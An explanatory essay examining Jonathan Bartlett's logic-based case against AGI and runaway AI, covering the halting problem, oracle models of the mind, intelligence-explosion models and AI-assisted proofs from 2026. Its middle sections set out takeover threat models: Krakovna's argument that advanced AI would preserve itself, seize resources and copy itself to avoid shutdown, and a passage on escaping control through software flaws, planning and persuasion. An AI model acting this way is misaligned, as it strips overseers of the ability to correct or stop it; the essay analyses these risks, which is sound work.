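# Jonathan Bartlett's case against artificial general intelligence and runaway AI

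## Jonathan Bartlett and the forecasts Bartlett disputes

Jonathan Bartlett is a software engineer and textbook author who doubts that artificial intelligence (AI) can match the human mind. His main reason comes from logic. A computer works out what follows from the assumptions people give it, but he argues that people seem able to find new assumptions where a computer cannot. Many researchers instead expect machines to equal human thinkers, then overtake them, and perhaps escape human control.

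Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks a person can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human across most fields. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI repeatedly designs better AI until humans are far behind. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life in ways no one can predict. Runaway AI is AI that escapes human control, whether or not an intelligence explosion comes first. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. These ideas are distinct, though people often conflate them. Superintelligence could arrive gradually, without an explosion, and an AI could escape control without being better than people at everything.

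### Bartlett's work and where it appears

The biography beneath *The Search for the Universal Algorithm Continues* (Mind Matters, 2021) describes Bartlett as a senior software engineer at McElroy Manufacturing, where he works on tablet-controlled machines and on mobile apps that help customers manage their equipment.

His textbooks have reached a wider public. In the first, *Programming from the Ground Up* (2004), he tried to teach complete beginners to program in assembly language, the readable form of the instructions that a processor runs. Most courses start with languages that hide the hardware. When the technology site Slashdot covered the book, readers left more than a thousand comments and argued over whether he was crazy to try. In Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett* (2021), an interview about the modernised version, *Learn to Program with Assembly*, Bartlett concedes that very few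 people used the original as their first programming book. He still thinks programmers need to learn assembly, and compares them to NASCAR drivers, who use the same pedals as everyone else but drive better because they know what the engine is doing.

Bartlett teaches others to follow a program one instruction at a time, so he knows what computers do. His argument also depends on the claim that human minds do something different, and his background gives him no special authority on that.

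Bartlett is also research and education director of the Blyth Institute, a think tank that studies the relationships between biology, cognitive science and engineering. In 2018 the institute launched a journal with Eric Holloway as managing editor and Bartlett as associate editor. *The Human Mind from a Computer Science Perspective* (Mind Matters, 2018) announced the journal as a forum for topics including the philosophy of mind as computer scientists see it. Holloway's own arguments about minds and machines are similar enough to Bartlett's that readers can easily attribute one man's claims to the other.

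Most of Bartlett's writing on AI appears in Mind Matters, an online magazine published by the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, where Bartlett is a senior fellow. The center is part of the Discovery Institute, a Seattle non-profit known mostly for promoting intelligent design. The center's *About the Center* describes a mission to explore AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", and its *What's at Stake in the Debate over AI* (2018) puts it on the side of humans "forever remaining exceptional in the face of machines". Because the center settled on its answer in advance, agreement among Mind Matters writers is weak evidence that their argument is good, though it may still be.

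Bartlett's own case takes up few pages in the magazine. He has written one full article there on mind and machine, Mind Matters' *Why I Doubt That AI Can Match the Human Mind* (2019), and restated its core in a few paragraphs of the 2021 column on universal algorithms. The article refers readers to a longer work of his for the idea that a grasp of infinity lets people bring in new axioms. That work, "Using Turing Oracles in Cognitive Models of Problem-Solving", is a chapter of some 24 pages in a 2014 book that he co-edited. A Turing oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. The magazine also carries his short comments on AI risk from 2019, a proposed framework for AI legislation from 2024, and many columns on products and companies, such as Bitcoin, Tesla's robot, Silicon Valley Bank and cloud hosting. The product columns occasionally touch on the larger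 question. In one about ChatGPT and Google, which Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett* page excerpts, he remarks that "you can't code the human mind into algorithms". In another, he praises the self-driving company Waymo for working on cars that drive themselves in cities, which he considers an engineering problem, rather than on total autonomy, which he considers a philosophical one.

He also joined Holloway and Robert J. Marks, the center's director, on podcasts that counted down the most overhyped AI stories of 2020 and then the year's real successes. The episode descriptions in Mind Matters' *Jonathan Bartlett* archive list topics, such as whether Elon Musk can merge man with machines, but include none of Bartlett's remarks. The newest columns on his Mind Matters author page seem to date from 2024, so readers have to infer what he would think of the AI systems of 2026 from an argument he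 made years earlier.

### Materialism is a separate question

Bartlett does not think science should start by assuming materialism, the view that everything, including minds, is physical. He makes this case most fully in a chapter against methodological naturalism, the rule that scientists may appeal only to natural causes. The chapter, translated into Polish as *Filozoficzne wady naturalizmu metodologicznego i perspektywy na przyszłość* (2017), argues largely from history. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers, who pictured nature as a machine, held that particles affect one another only by contact. Newton's gravity acted at a distance, and Leibniz complained that this was supernatural. The mechanical philosophers' successors accepted Newton's gravity and adopted determinism, but quantum mechanics then made randomness fundamental to physics.

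Bartlett concludes that "natural" has tended to mean whatever the prejudices of the period allowed. He gives a modern example, the view that a natural phenomenon is one that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could compute. He thinks this view is also a prejudice to overcome. He accepts that scientists may choose naturalistic methods for a particular field, but he objects to making that choice binding on everyone.

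Even if Bartlett is right about all of this, the history shows only that scientists have been wrong about what nature can contain and may be wrong again. It does not show that human minds do anything a computer can't. For that, Bartlett needs his argument about computation, which readers should judge separately.

An unsigned note beneath the 2019 article links the two, suggesting that materialism leads many people to take AI's success for granted. Bartlett does not use this point in his argument there. He reasons from axioms, programs and proofs, and sets consciousness and emotion aside as further hurdles for AI. His metaphysics is a poor reason to accept or reject his conclusion. A materialist could accept it by supposing that brains exploit some physical process no computer can reproduce, and someone who believes in immaterial minds could reject it because a machine without a mind might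 still do the same intellectual work.

### From Good's machine to the singularity

The oldest of the forecasts dates from 1965, when the computer scientist I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion.

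Given the definition, the first step is hard to fault. The open questions are whether anyone can build the first such machine and whether each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Bartlett's argument bears on the first question, while the economists who model intelligence explosions focus mostly on the second.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, predicts that the singularity will arrive in 2045 and that people will merge with the machines. He argues that computing has improved exponentially for decades, so abilities that look remote may be close. Kurzweil spoke at a 2019 technology summit that the Bradley Center sponsored, and Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil’s Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?* reports what a panel, which did not include Bartlett, said afterwards. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence,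 warned, "If we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong." That is a good reason to distrust a precise date, but a weaker reason to think the singularity will never happen. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, responded to Kurzweil's claim that the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero had needed no instructions. In an objection similar to Bartlett's, Montañez said a human still had to define the incentives and encode the assumptions.

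An exponential trend becomes much steeper if each doubling speeds up the next. Ray Solomonoff described how this could happen in 1985, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, works through his example. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI now does the research behind each doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third takes six months. If this continues indefinitely, the times add up to four years, when computing speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians also call this a singularity, meaning only that a quantity in a model reaches infinity at a finite time. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to do so. The question is how far real growth follows the model before something stops it.

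Recent models put the same idea in an equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, t is time, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. Growth is exponential when r is 1, and A reaches infinity in finite time when r is greater than 1. In one version, A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research labour, and r = 1 + λ − β if the stock of computing power is fixed. The term λ drops below 1 when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and β is larger the faster good ideas become hard to find. A therefore reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β, meaning that extra labour speeds up research more than the growing scarcity of ideas slows it down.

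The Forethought essay makes this outcome look less likely. Improvement comes in rounds, because each system has to be designed and trained before it can help build the next. The length of a round is the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the curve cannot go vertical, however large the individual improvements are. A true singularity requires the generation time to shrink quickly towards zero, and according to the essay, it is highly unlikely that anyone can bring it arbitrarily close.

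A minimum doubling time would prevent a singularity in the mathematician's sense, but that might not matter much to people living through the growth that remained possible. If no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years. After that, speed doubles every month, increasing about 4,000-fold each year until some other limit intervenes.

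The dangers the essay describes don't depend on a vertical curve either. AI capabilities could outpace safety research and society's ability to respond. A single misaligned AI that helped build its successors could deliberately corrupt all of them. Part of the loop already exists, since AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helps write the code for new AI systems. A weak loop, in which people still do nearly all the work, doesn't require AGI. But the efficiency model starts with AI that can do research and development as well as a human, which is close to AGI, and Bartlett would reject that premise.

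### Krakovna's case without an explosion

Viktoriya Krakovna's forecast is the hardest for Bartlett to answer. In 2015, as an AI and statistics researcher at Harvard, she argued that advanced AI would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters' *Are we risking a planetary AI intelligence explosion?* quotes her at length. She argues that developers have reason to keep improving AI until it hits physical limits, and that those limits, if there are any, are probably above human ability in many respects. Even slow progress could therefore take AI beyond human ability in those respects.

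Krakovna's argument depends mostly on her next claim, that sufficiently advanced systems would by default try to preserve themselves, acquire resources and protect their objectives, whatever those objectives were. She draws on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A system built to sell shoes will sell fewer of them if someone switches it off, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power, so a system could behave this way without malice or a survival instinct. Krakovna compares this to the way people destroy animal habitats, usually because they want what is on the land and not because they have anything against the animals.

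Krakovna argues that a system could learn from its designers what people value without adopting those values itself. People understand the purpose evolution shaped their appetites to serve, and they eat sugar anyway. She also doubts that containment would hold. A general AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers and become very hard to shut down, and researchers would be tempted to skip any precaution that got in their way.

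This argument has a gap, because a system that could use more resources will not necessarily try to seize them. Much depends on how far ahead it plans and how hard it pursues its goal, and "by default" leaves considerable uncertainty about both. Still, Krakovna does not need every system to behave this way. Although she writes about general AI, her reasoning seems to require only a machine that plans well enough to get around the people trying to stop it. A refutation of Good would not refute her argument unless it also showed that machines cannot become that capable.

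Mind Matters asked Bartlett for comment on these worries. In his short printed reply, he said the danger lies in what people falsely think AI can do. He did not directly address any of Krakovna's premises. Any answer he has to Good or Krakovna has to come from his argument about axioms.

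## Bartlett's argument that computers cannot supply new axioms

An axiom is a statement that a formal system takes as given, and a theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Bartlett based his 2019 article for Mind Matters on this distinction. He was replying to a reader who had asked why the magazine still doubted AI after so many advances. He writes that computers are "exclusively theorem generators", while humans "appear to be axiom generators". He is right to be more cautious about humans, because mathematicians have proved a good deal about what computers cannot do and very little about what people can do.

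Bartlett grants that computers process theorems several orders of magnitude better than people do, but denies that extra speed will ever enable them to produce a new axiom.

### What a program cannot tell about other programs

Bartlett's main evidence is the halting problem, the task of deciding, for any program, whether it will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs. Suppose that every program has a number and that some program computes H(x, y), which equals 1 if program x eventually stops when given the input y, and 0 if it runs forever. Then someone could write another program, D, that takes a number x, computes H(x, x), and loops forever if the answer is 1 but stops if it is 0. Let d be D's number. Given d as input, D stops exactly when H(d, d) = 0, which means that it stops exactly when it runs forever. This is a contradiction, so no program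 computes H.

Many individual cases are still easy. For example, a loop might start with a positive whole number and repeatedly subtract one until it reaches zero. Nobody can run it from every starting number, but a person can see that it will always stop, because a positive whole number cannot keep falling forever without reaching zero.

A different loop goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is false, the loop will eventually stop at a counterexample. If it is true, the loop will run forever, but running it will never show this. Until someone proves or refutes the conjecture, neither people nor the computer can determine whether the loop stops. For more than three centuries, nobody knew whether a similar loop that looks for a counterexample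 to Fermat's Last Theorem would stop. Andrew Wiles's proof in the 1990s showed that it never would.

Bartlett argues that a computer can recognise certain traits of programs that stop, or of programs that don't, only if programmers teach it to. Each trait is an axiom that someone has added. Without that help, he says, computers have trouble with practically any program that contains a loop, unless they run it to the end.

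Bartlett's claim that computers cannot supply new axioms is too strong. Termination provers, such as AProVE and Microsoft's Terminator, can show that many loops stop without running them. They search for a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall below some floor. Given a loop that adds one to x as long as x is less than y, a prover can take the formula ax + by + c and solve for values of a, b and c that give such a quantity. One solution is y − x, which no programmer chose for this loop. Bartlett can answer that people still supplied the method, including the template and the rule that such a quantity cannot fall forever. That is true, but by that standard most students who prove that a loop stops supply no new axioms either, because they learned the method from a teacher.

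### Why there is no super-axiom

Bartlett says that AI researchers keep finding more fundamental axioms. One generation starts from A, B and C, and the next finds D, E and F, from which A, B and C follow as theorems. He argues that this process could not end in a "super-axiom" that reduces all the others to theorems, by the same logic that makes the halting problem unsolvable.

Bartlett leaves out the proof, but he is right. Suppose a program could print a list of true axioms, one after another, that settled every claim of the form "program P never stops". A single super-axiom would be the shortest such list. Now take any program P and alternate between running it for one more step and deriving one more theorem from the axioms. If P stops, running it will eventually show that. If P never stops, the theorem that it never stops will eventually appear, and it cannot appear by mistake because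 the axioms are all true. This procedure would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so no such list exists.

Every list of this kind therefore leaves out some truths about programs that never stop. Anyone who knows one of those truths can add it as a new axiom, but the longer list will leave out others. Bartlett (2023), in *Causal Capabilities of Teleology and Teleonomy in Life and Evolution*, a paper about purpose in biology, traces the idea to Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that some mathematical statements cannot be proved within their own axiomatic framework. He also cites Rice's theorem of 1953, which extends Turing's result from whether a program stops to every non-trivial question about what it computes.

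The proof shows only that no program can find all the axioms, which is a much narrower claim than the slogan about theorem generators. It leaves open whether a program can find a new one. A program can trivially produce every true axiom by printing every sentence that the symbols of arithmetic allow, but it is hard to tell which of those sentences are true.

The proof also covers only programs that never accept a false axiom, and people do accept them. Gottlob Frege tried to found arithmetic on an axiom he presented as a law of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it led to a contradiction. A fair comparison would let programs guess at axioms and sometimes retract them, as people do, and the halting problem does not settle which would do better.

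### Second-order logic, infinity and new geometries

Bartlett considers the gap between axioms and theorems "essentially the same" as the gap between second-order and first-order logic. First-order logic allows statements about things, such as "every number has a successor". Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties or all sets of things. Bartlett's example is the well-ordering property of the natural numbers, which is that every non-empty set of them has a smallest member. The countdown loop relies on this property, because a countdown that never ended would pass through a set of numbers with no smallest member.

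The comparison has some basis, because a program can list every valid statement in first-order logic, meaning every statement that is true whatever the subject matter, but no program can do this for full second-order logic. According to Bartlett, so-called second-order processors reduce some second-order statements to first-order ones and work on those. People discover truths about the rest and then encode them as axioms.

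Bartlett then speculates ("if I were to hazard a guess") that computers break down at infinity. The halting problem is about programs that run forever, and second-order statements require infinitely many comparisons. He invites readers to imagine how a program could establish the well-ordering property without using another second-order principle.

A person couldn't do it either. The usual proof relies on mathematical induction, the principle that a property holds of every natural number if it holds of zero and always carries over from one number to the next. But induction in this form is itself second-order, and for the natural numbers it is equivalent to well-ordering. Mathematicians accept one or the other because it seems obvious. Bartlett could reply, perhaps rightly, that this is what he means by generating an axiom, and that a machine would have had to wait for someone to supply it.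 But people accept the principle with finite brains after seeing a finite number of examples, and nothing in the logic shows that a program could not do the same.

Bartlett calls the axioms discussed so far "dependent", because a system implies them even though no one can deduce them within it. He calls axioms that set a system's ground rules "independent". His example is non-Euclidean geometry. Euclid assumed, in effect, that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to another line. Nineteenth-century mathematicians tried assuming that more than one does, and got a different geometry that was just as consistent. Bartlett concludes that in all these cases people supply the axioms and computers derive theorems from them.

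Geometry is the weakest of his examples. A program could mechanically replace an axiom with its opposite. The mathematicians' achievement was to see that the result made sense and was worth studying. The theorems about halting don't bear on whether a machine could judge that.

### The mind as a halting oracle

Bartlett's 2014 chapter on Turing oracles appeared in *Engineering and the Ultimate*, a collection from Blyth Institute Press. According to Holloway's summary in Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle*, Bartlett proposes to model the human mind as a halting oracle, which answers the halting problem for every ordinary program.

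Turing introduced oracles in his doctoral thesis of 1938, as the philosopher Jack Copeland explains in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. An ordinary Turing machine has six basic operations, such as reading a symbol, writing one and moving its tape. Turing added another that returns the values of a function no ordinary machine can compute, such as H. He left open how it might do so. As Bartlett points out, mathematicians can still reason about a function they cannot compute, so a theorist can put one into a model of the mind.

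The obvious objection is that people are not halting oracles. For example, no one knows whether a program that stops only when it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture will ever stop. Holloway replies that there is a range of "partial" oracles between an ordinary computer and a complete halting oracle. He suggests starting with all the problems that a complete oracle can solve and removing one. The remaining set is still infinite and no program can decide it, and this can hold even if infinitely many problems are removed.

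Removing one problem makes no real difference, since a program attached to the oracle could store the missing answer. But Holloway is right that weaker oracles are possible. Copeland cites work by logicians in the 1950s and 1960s showing that some classes of problem are too hard for any Turing machine but easier than the halting problem.

So a partial oracle is a coherent idea, and the objection doesn't refute Bartlett. But it is now hard to see what would refute him. Whenever people fail to settle a halting question, a defender can say that the question lies outside their part of the oracle. People's successes don't prove much either, because they have settled only a finite number of halting questions, and an ordinary program could store all those answers in a table.

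Holloway suggests how one might detect an oracle. Someone who wants the next hit app could describe it to a computer and have the computer try every possible program until one fits. The search could get stuck on a program that never stops. Switching between programs avoids this but makes the search very slow. A partial oracle would speed it up by ruling out some of the programs that never stop. Holloway therefore thinks one could infer an oracle as the best explanation of what a process achieves. However, an experienced programmer also skips hopeless programs, and experience explains that without an oracle. To rule out this ordinary explanation, one would have to know how well the best possible program could search.

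In Mind Matters' *Could AI think like a human, given infinite resources?*, Holloway goes further than Bartlett's article. He argues that an AI could not match a person even if it had unlimited storage and a device that froze the rest of the world while it thought. Every program that halts will do so eventually, but the AI does not know how many will, so it never knows when to stop waiting, and the world stays frozen. This follows only if the AI must wait for certainty. People make decisions without it, and an AI could too. Holloway also assumes that the mind is a halting oracle, which is the point in dispute.

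Copeland raises a further difficulty against the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. Penrose argues from the results of Gödel and Turing that mathematicians do not find truths by any Turing-computable procedure that they could know to be sound. Copeland observes that the same argument works against machines with a halting oracle, because these machines have a halting problem of their own, which none of them can solve. It also works against partial oracles. Penrose seems willing to accept this. In a 2012 talk, *The Problem of Modelling the Mathematical Mind*, he proposed a "cautious oracle" as a more human version of Turing's oracle and then argued that even this fails to capture human understanding.

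Bartlett can avoid the regress if he drops any suggestion that logic requires the oracle and treats it as a hypothesis that fits the evidence, but he then has to produce that evidence.

### Machines that exceed Turing's

Copeland argues in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that Turing's work does not guarantee that a computer can simulate the brain, though many philosophers have thought it does. This helps Bartlett's case. Turing's thesis was about what a person could calculate by following exact instructions with pencil and paper and no insight, and it sets no limit on what a brain can do. According to Copeland, nothing known rules out the brain computing more than any Turing machine can.

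It sets no limit on other machines either. Copeland describes an idealised device that stores numbers as exact quantities of electric charge. It could determine whether any two numbers were equal, even if their decimals went on forever, and no Turing machine can do this for every pair of numbers that Turing machines can generate. Copeland means only to show that such a machine is conceivable. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that background noise would destroy the extra precision in any real system. Copeland answers that mathematicians have described neural networks with limited precision that still compute what Turing machines cannot. Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, agreed in *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?* (2002) that no one should assume, without investigation, that the physical world is computable.

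Bartlett concludes his article by calling the difference between mind and machine one "of kind, not of quantity". If Copeland is right, that conclusion is too broad. An oracle machine still follows a finite program one step at a time. If the brain contained a physical oracle, engineers might learn to build one, and the difference would then separate minds only from present-day computers, not from machines in general. Bartlett's conclusion requires an oracle that no mechanism could contain. His 2023 paper moves toward this view. It uses the limits of computation as a rough guide to the limits of material causes, and suggests that purposes which do not reduce to mechanism act like non-computable functions. But the halting problem gives no reason to believe this claim about what the world contains.

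### What the history of mathematics suggests

In 1947 Turing remarked that no machine could sort all the provable formulas of a system from the unprovable ones, whereas a mathematician would "search around and find new methods of proof". Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, makes this precise by asking whether the sequence of methods would be computable if mathematicians had unlimited time and paper and went on producing new methods forever.

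Bartlett thinks the history of science and mathematics suggests people will go on generating axioms, and he regards the great discoveries of mathematics as discoveries of new ones. But history cannot prove that the mind is non-computable, because people have written down only finitely many axioms, and for any finite list there is a program that prints it. Such a program would be a poor model of a mathematician, but it would be consistent with the historical record.

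Bartlett has a reasonable answer to this in his 2023 paper. He says that no finite set of data can prove that a process is random, yet scientists test for randomness anyway. In one type of experiment on bacteria, for example, biologists presume that their counts follow a random pattern called the Poisson distribution if the mean equals the variance, although infinitely many other patterns would pass the same test. Scientists could test models that contain an oracle in the same way. Nobody could predict the oracle's individual answers, but a model might predict how often they come or how they are distributed.

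That would help Bartlett only if the oracle model predicted something about how people find axioms that no plausible computable model also predicts. His discussion of testing includes no such prediction.

His reading of the history is also open to doubt. Since the 1920s mathematicians have had a standard set of axioms for set theory, and nearly everything they have proved since follows from it. Most of their discoveries have been new concepts and proofs. In Bartlett's terms these are theorems, which he accepts that computers can produce.

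The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable, because computability is a mathematical notion. No such argument has won the general acceptance that the halting proof has. He concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. Rapaport was drafting his side of a planned debate book with Selmer Bringsjord, whose arguments that minds exceed computers Bartlett cites in support. Rapaport's point is decisive against anyone who claims to have proved that minds are non-computable, but Bartlett claims only a doubt, and the lack of a proof does not show that minds are computable.

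Bartlett raises one objection to his own argument, which is that people may have a fixed stock of axioms and merely get better at expressing them. If so, he concedes, they will eventually run out, and it is "very possible" that computers will reach parity with them. He adds that this would mean the end of science and mathematics, which makes the possibility sound remote. But mathematicians have worked from much the same axioms for a century and have not run out of things to prove. A fixed stock of axioms would not end mathematics, so computers could reach parity while mathematics continued.

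## Whether limits on computation rule out AGI and runaway AI

Bartlett's 2019 article ends by doubting that AI can match human intelligence. It doesn't mention an intelligence explosion or an AI takeover. To conclude from it that runaway AI is impossible, a reader has to add several steps. The full chain might go like this:

1. Computers derive theorems and cannot supply axioms. (Bartlett states this.)
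2. People appear to supply new axioms. (Bartlett states this, with the same caution.)
3. AI will therefore probably never match human cognitive ability, so there will be no AGI. (Bartlett states the doubt about matching people. The link to AGI is reconstructed.)
4. Without AGI, AI cannot take over the work of designing better AI, so there will be no intelligence explosion. (Reconstructed.)
5. An AI that cannot match people cannot escape their control. (Reconstructed.)

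The step to AGI is almost a matter of definition, since a single human intellectual task that no computer could do would rule AGI out. But this result is weak, because a machine that occasionally needed a mathematician to supply an axiom, and did everything else better than any person, would not be AGI and could still be dangerous. Any reassurance about runaway AI has to come from the last two steps, and Bartlett's article gives no argument for either.

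### Bartlett's reading of Drexler

Bartlett came closest to discussing a different route to superintelligence in June 2019, when he responded to a Singularity Hub article by Thomas Hornigold. The article described Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler in which narrow AI systems get better at their own tasks and spread to new ones until together they can do nearly everything. Hornigold compared the program at the centre to a search engine that matches each request to a service that can handle it. In *How Do You Explain That Machines Won’t Really Think Like People?*, published by Mind Matters, Bartlett wrote that, reading between the lines, he took the "new model" of general AI to be that nobody will develop general AI. He thought its supporters called it a new model to avoid looking like pessimists.

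Drexler's own text does not support this reading. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that AI services could reach a superintelligent level, and that one of them would be developing new services. If advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks bit by bit, AI can also gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do, and each advance then speeds up the next. Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He denies only that the process needs a single agent that keeps rewriting itself. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoided the term AGI because people take it to mean an agent.

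Bartlett is therefore right if "general AI" means a single artificial mind, which Drexler thinks is unnecessary. But if it means AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks, Drexler describes a way to achieve it.

Bartlett would presumably reject the assumption that AI can automate every human task, but Drexler's forecast does not fail without it. Drexler wrote in 2019 that automated searches for better AI designs still relied on people to define what to search through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come". This is close to Bartlett's view that people supply the axioms. But Drexler argued that automating the rest could still greatly speed up testing and applying human ideas.

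Drexler is more reassuring about control. He describes a translation service with broad knowledge of psychology, history and engineering that it uses only to translate texts. Each job ends when the translation is done, so the system has little use for extra resources or for staying switched on, which Krakovna expects advanced systems to seek by default. Drexler also warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents. The safety he describes depends on how people design and use the systems, and it would disappear if they chose to build something else. If Bartlett had found a limit on computation, it would be very valuable because it would hold whatever people chose to build.

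### Whether a dangerous AI needs new axioms

A difference in kind between minds and machines doesn't determine which will win a contest. In chess, for example, the rules serve as axioms, and whether a player can force a win from a given position follows from them. Programs beat the best human players without adding any new rules.

Much of what an AI would need to do to escape control also consists of drawing consequences from given information. The code and the way the hardware runs it determine whether a piece of software has a flaw that would let an intruder in. Working out which plan is likely to succeed means drawing consequences from a goal and a description of the world. Persuasion fits this pattern less well, because nobody has axioms for what people will believe. But a system can learn from examples which messages tend to work, and the halting problem doesn't limit it to human-level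 skill at this.

Bartlett concedes in his Mind Matters article that computers far outdo people at deriving theorems. The mathematics of 2026 shows that this concession covers much more than the fast but routine calculation a reader in 2019 might have taken it to mean.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and that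 it proves the right statement. Several independent checkers had accepted it, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false proof.

Lean also lists the axioms that a proof uses. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick a member from any nonempty collection. The third treats related objects as equal within a construction that groups them together. In a separate check, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found only the same three axioms.

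The Riemann hypothesis turned out to follow from axioms that mathematicians already accepted, so Claude added no axiom, and the result does not refute Bartlett's strict claim. In principle, a program that listed every proof from those axioms would eventually have proved the hypothesis, though far too slowly to be of any use.

The same fact makes the strict claim much less reassuring. Mathematicians had the axioms and badly wanted the proof, but they still couldn't find it. A machine that works only from human axioms can evidently reach conclusions that people cannot foresee, but to contain an AI, they need to foresee what it might do.

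Bartlett might reply that the hard part was finding some new idea. But Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge credits the decisive idea to Claude. Mathematicians had used an older technique, Stepanov's method, to prove a version of the hypothesis for certain curves with the help of polynomials that have a zero repeated many times. Nobody knew what the equivalent of a repeated zero would be for the ordinary whole numbers. Claude's idea was to imitate one with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry functions from one group of symmetries to another.

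This is a problem for Bartlett whichever way he uses "axiom". He sometimes uses the word loosely, for any insight that people have to give a computer before it can solve a type of problem, and Claude seems to have supplied one in that sense. In the strict sense, Claude supplied none, but then the proof is another great discovery that needed no new axiom, contrary to his view of how mathematics advances.

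The case is limited evidence of what AI can do alone. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a Quanta Magazine report that stresses how much expert guidance Alpöge gave Claude. Quanta contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), three papers from that release, which had no Lean code, were retracted because of a sign error.

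No one, including Alpöge, could explain the Riemann proof from end to end when he released it. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove. Work that nobody can follow is harder to supervise, and a machine could get around people even if it produces truths without understanding them, as someone might conclude from this case.

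Two other results from 2026 support the same conclusion. In September OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result in November. Their proof, also heavily AI-assisted, needs no outside force.

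The other result is an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song found a method that makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified them. This nearly reverses the division of labour that Bartlett describes, because the AI supplied the main ideas and people did much of the tidying up.

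All three results are still theorems. An AI would count against Bartlett's strict claim only if it proposed a new axiom, perhaps for set theory, that mathematicians came to accept on its merits. None of these systems did that, but an AI could become very dangerous without doing it.

### Whether AI can improve itself by search and testing

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines. In current practice, this largely means changing a model's design or training, running the new version and measuring whether it does better. An AI doing this work has to search for changes and test them, but it doesn't have to prove in advance that a change will help, and it doesn't need a new axiom to detect a higher score.

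The halting problem is not much of an obstacle here either. An engineer who can't tell whether an experiment will ever finish can set a time limit. A program can always find out whether another program stops within a million steps by running it for up to a million steps.

A better reply, suggested by Bartlett's article, is that if only people can find the more powerful axioms that move AI research forward, AI might refine its existing methods and then stall until a person thinks of the next major one. This could happen. But such an "axiom" is a good idea about how to build a learning system, and no theorem shows that computers cannot have good ideas. Only evidence of what AI does can settle the question.

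The evidence so far is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. AI research needs these kinds of skill, but the trend doesn't show that AI is causing its own improvement, because people have also been spending much more on chips and research.

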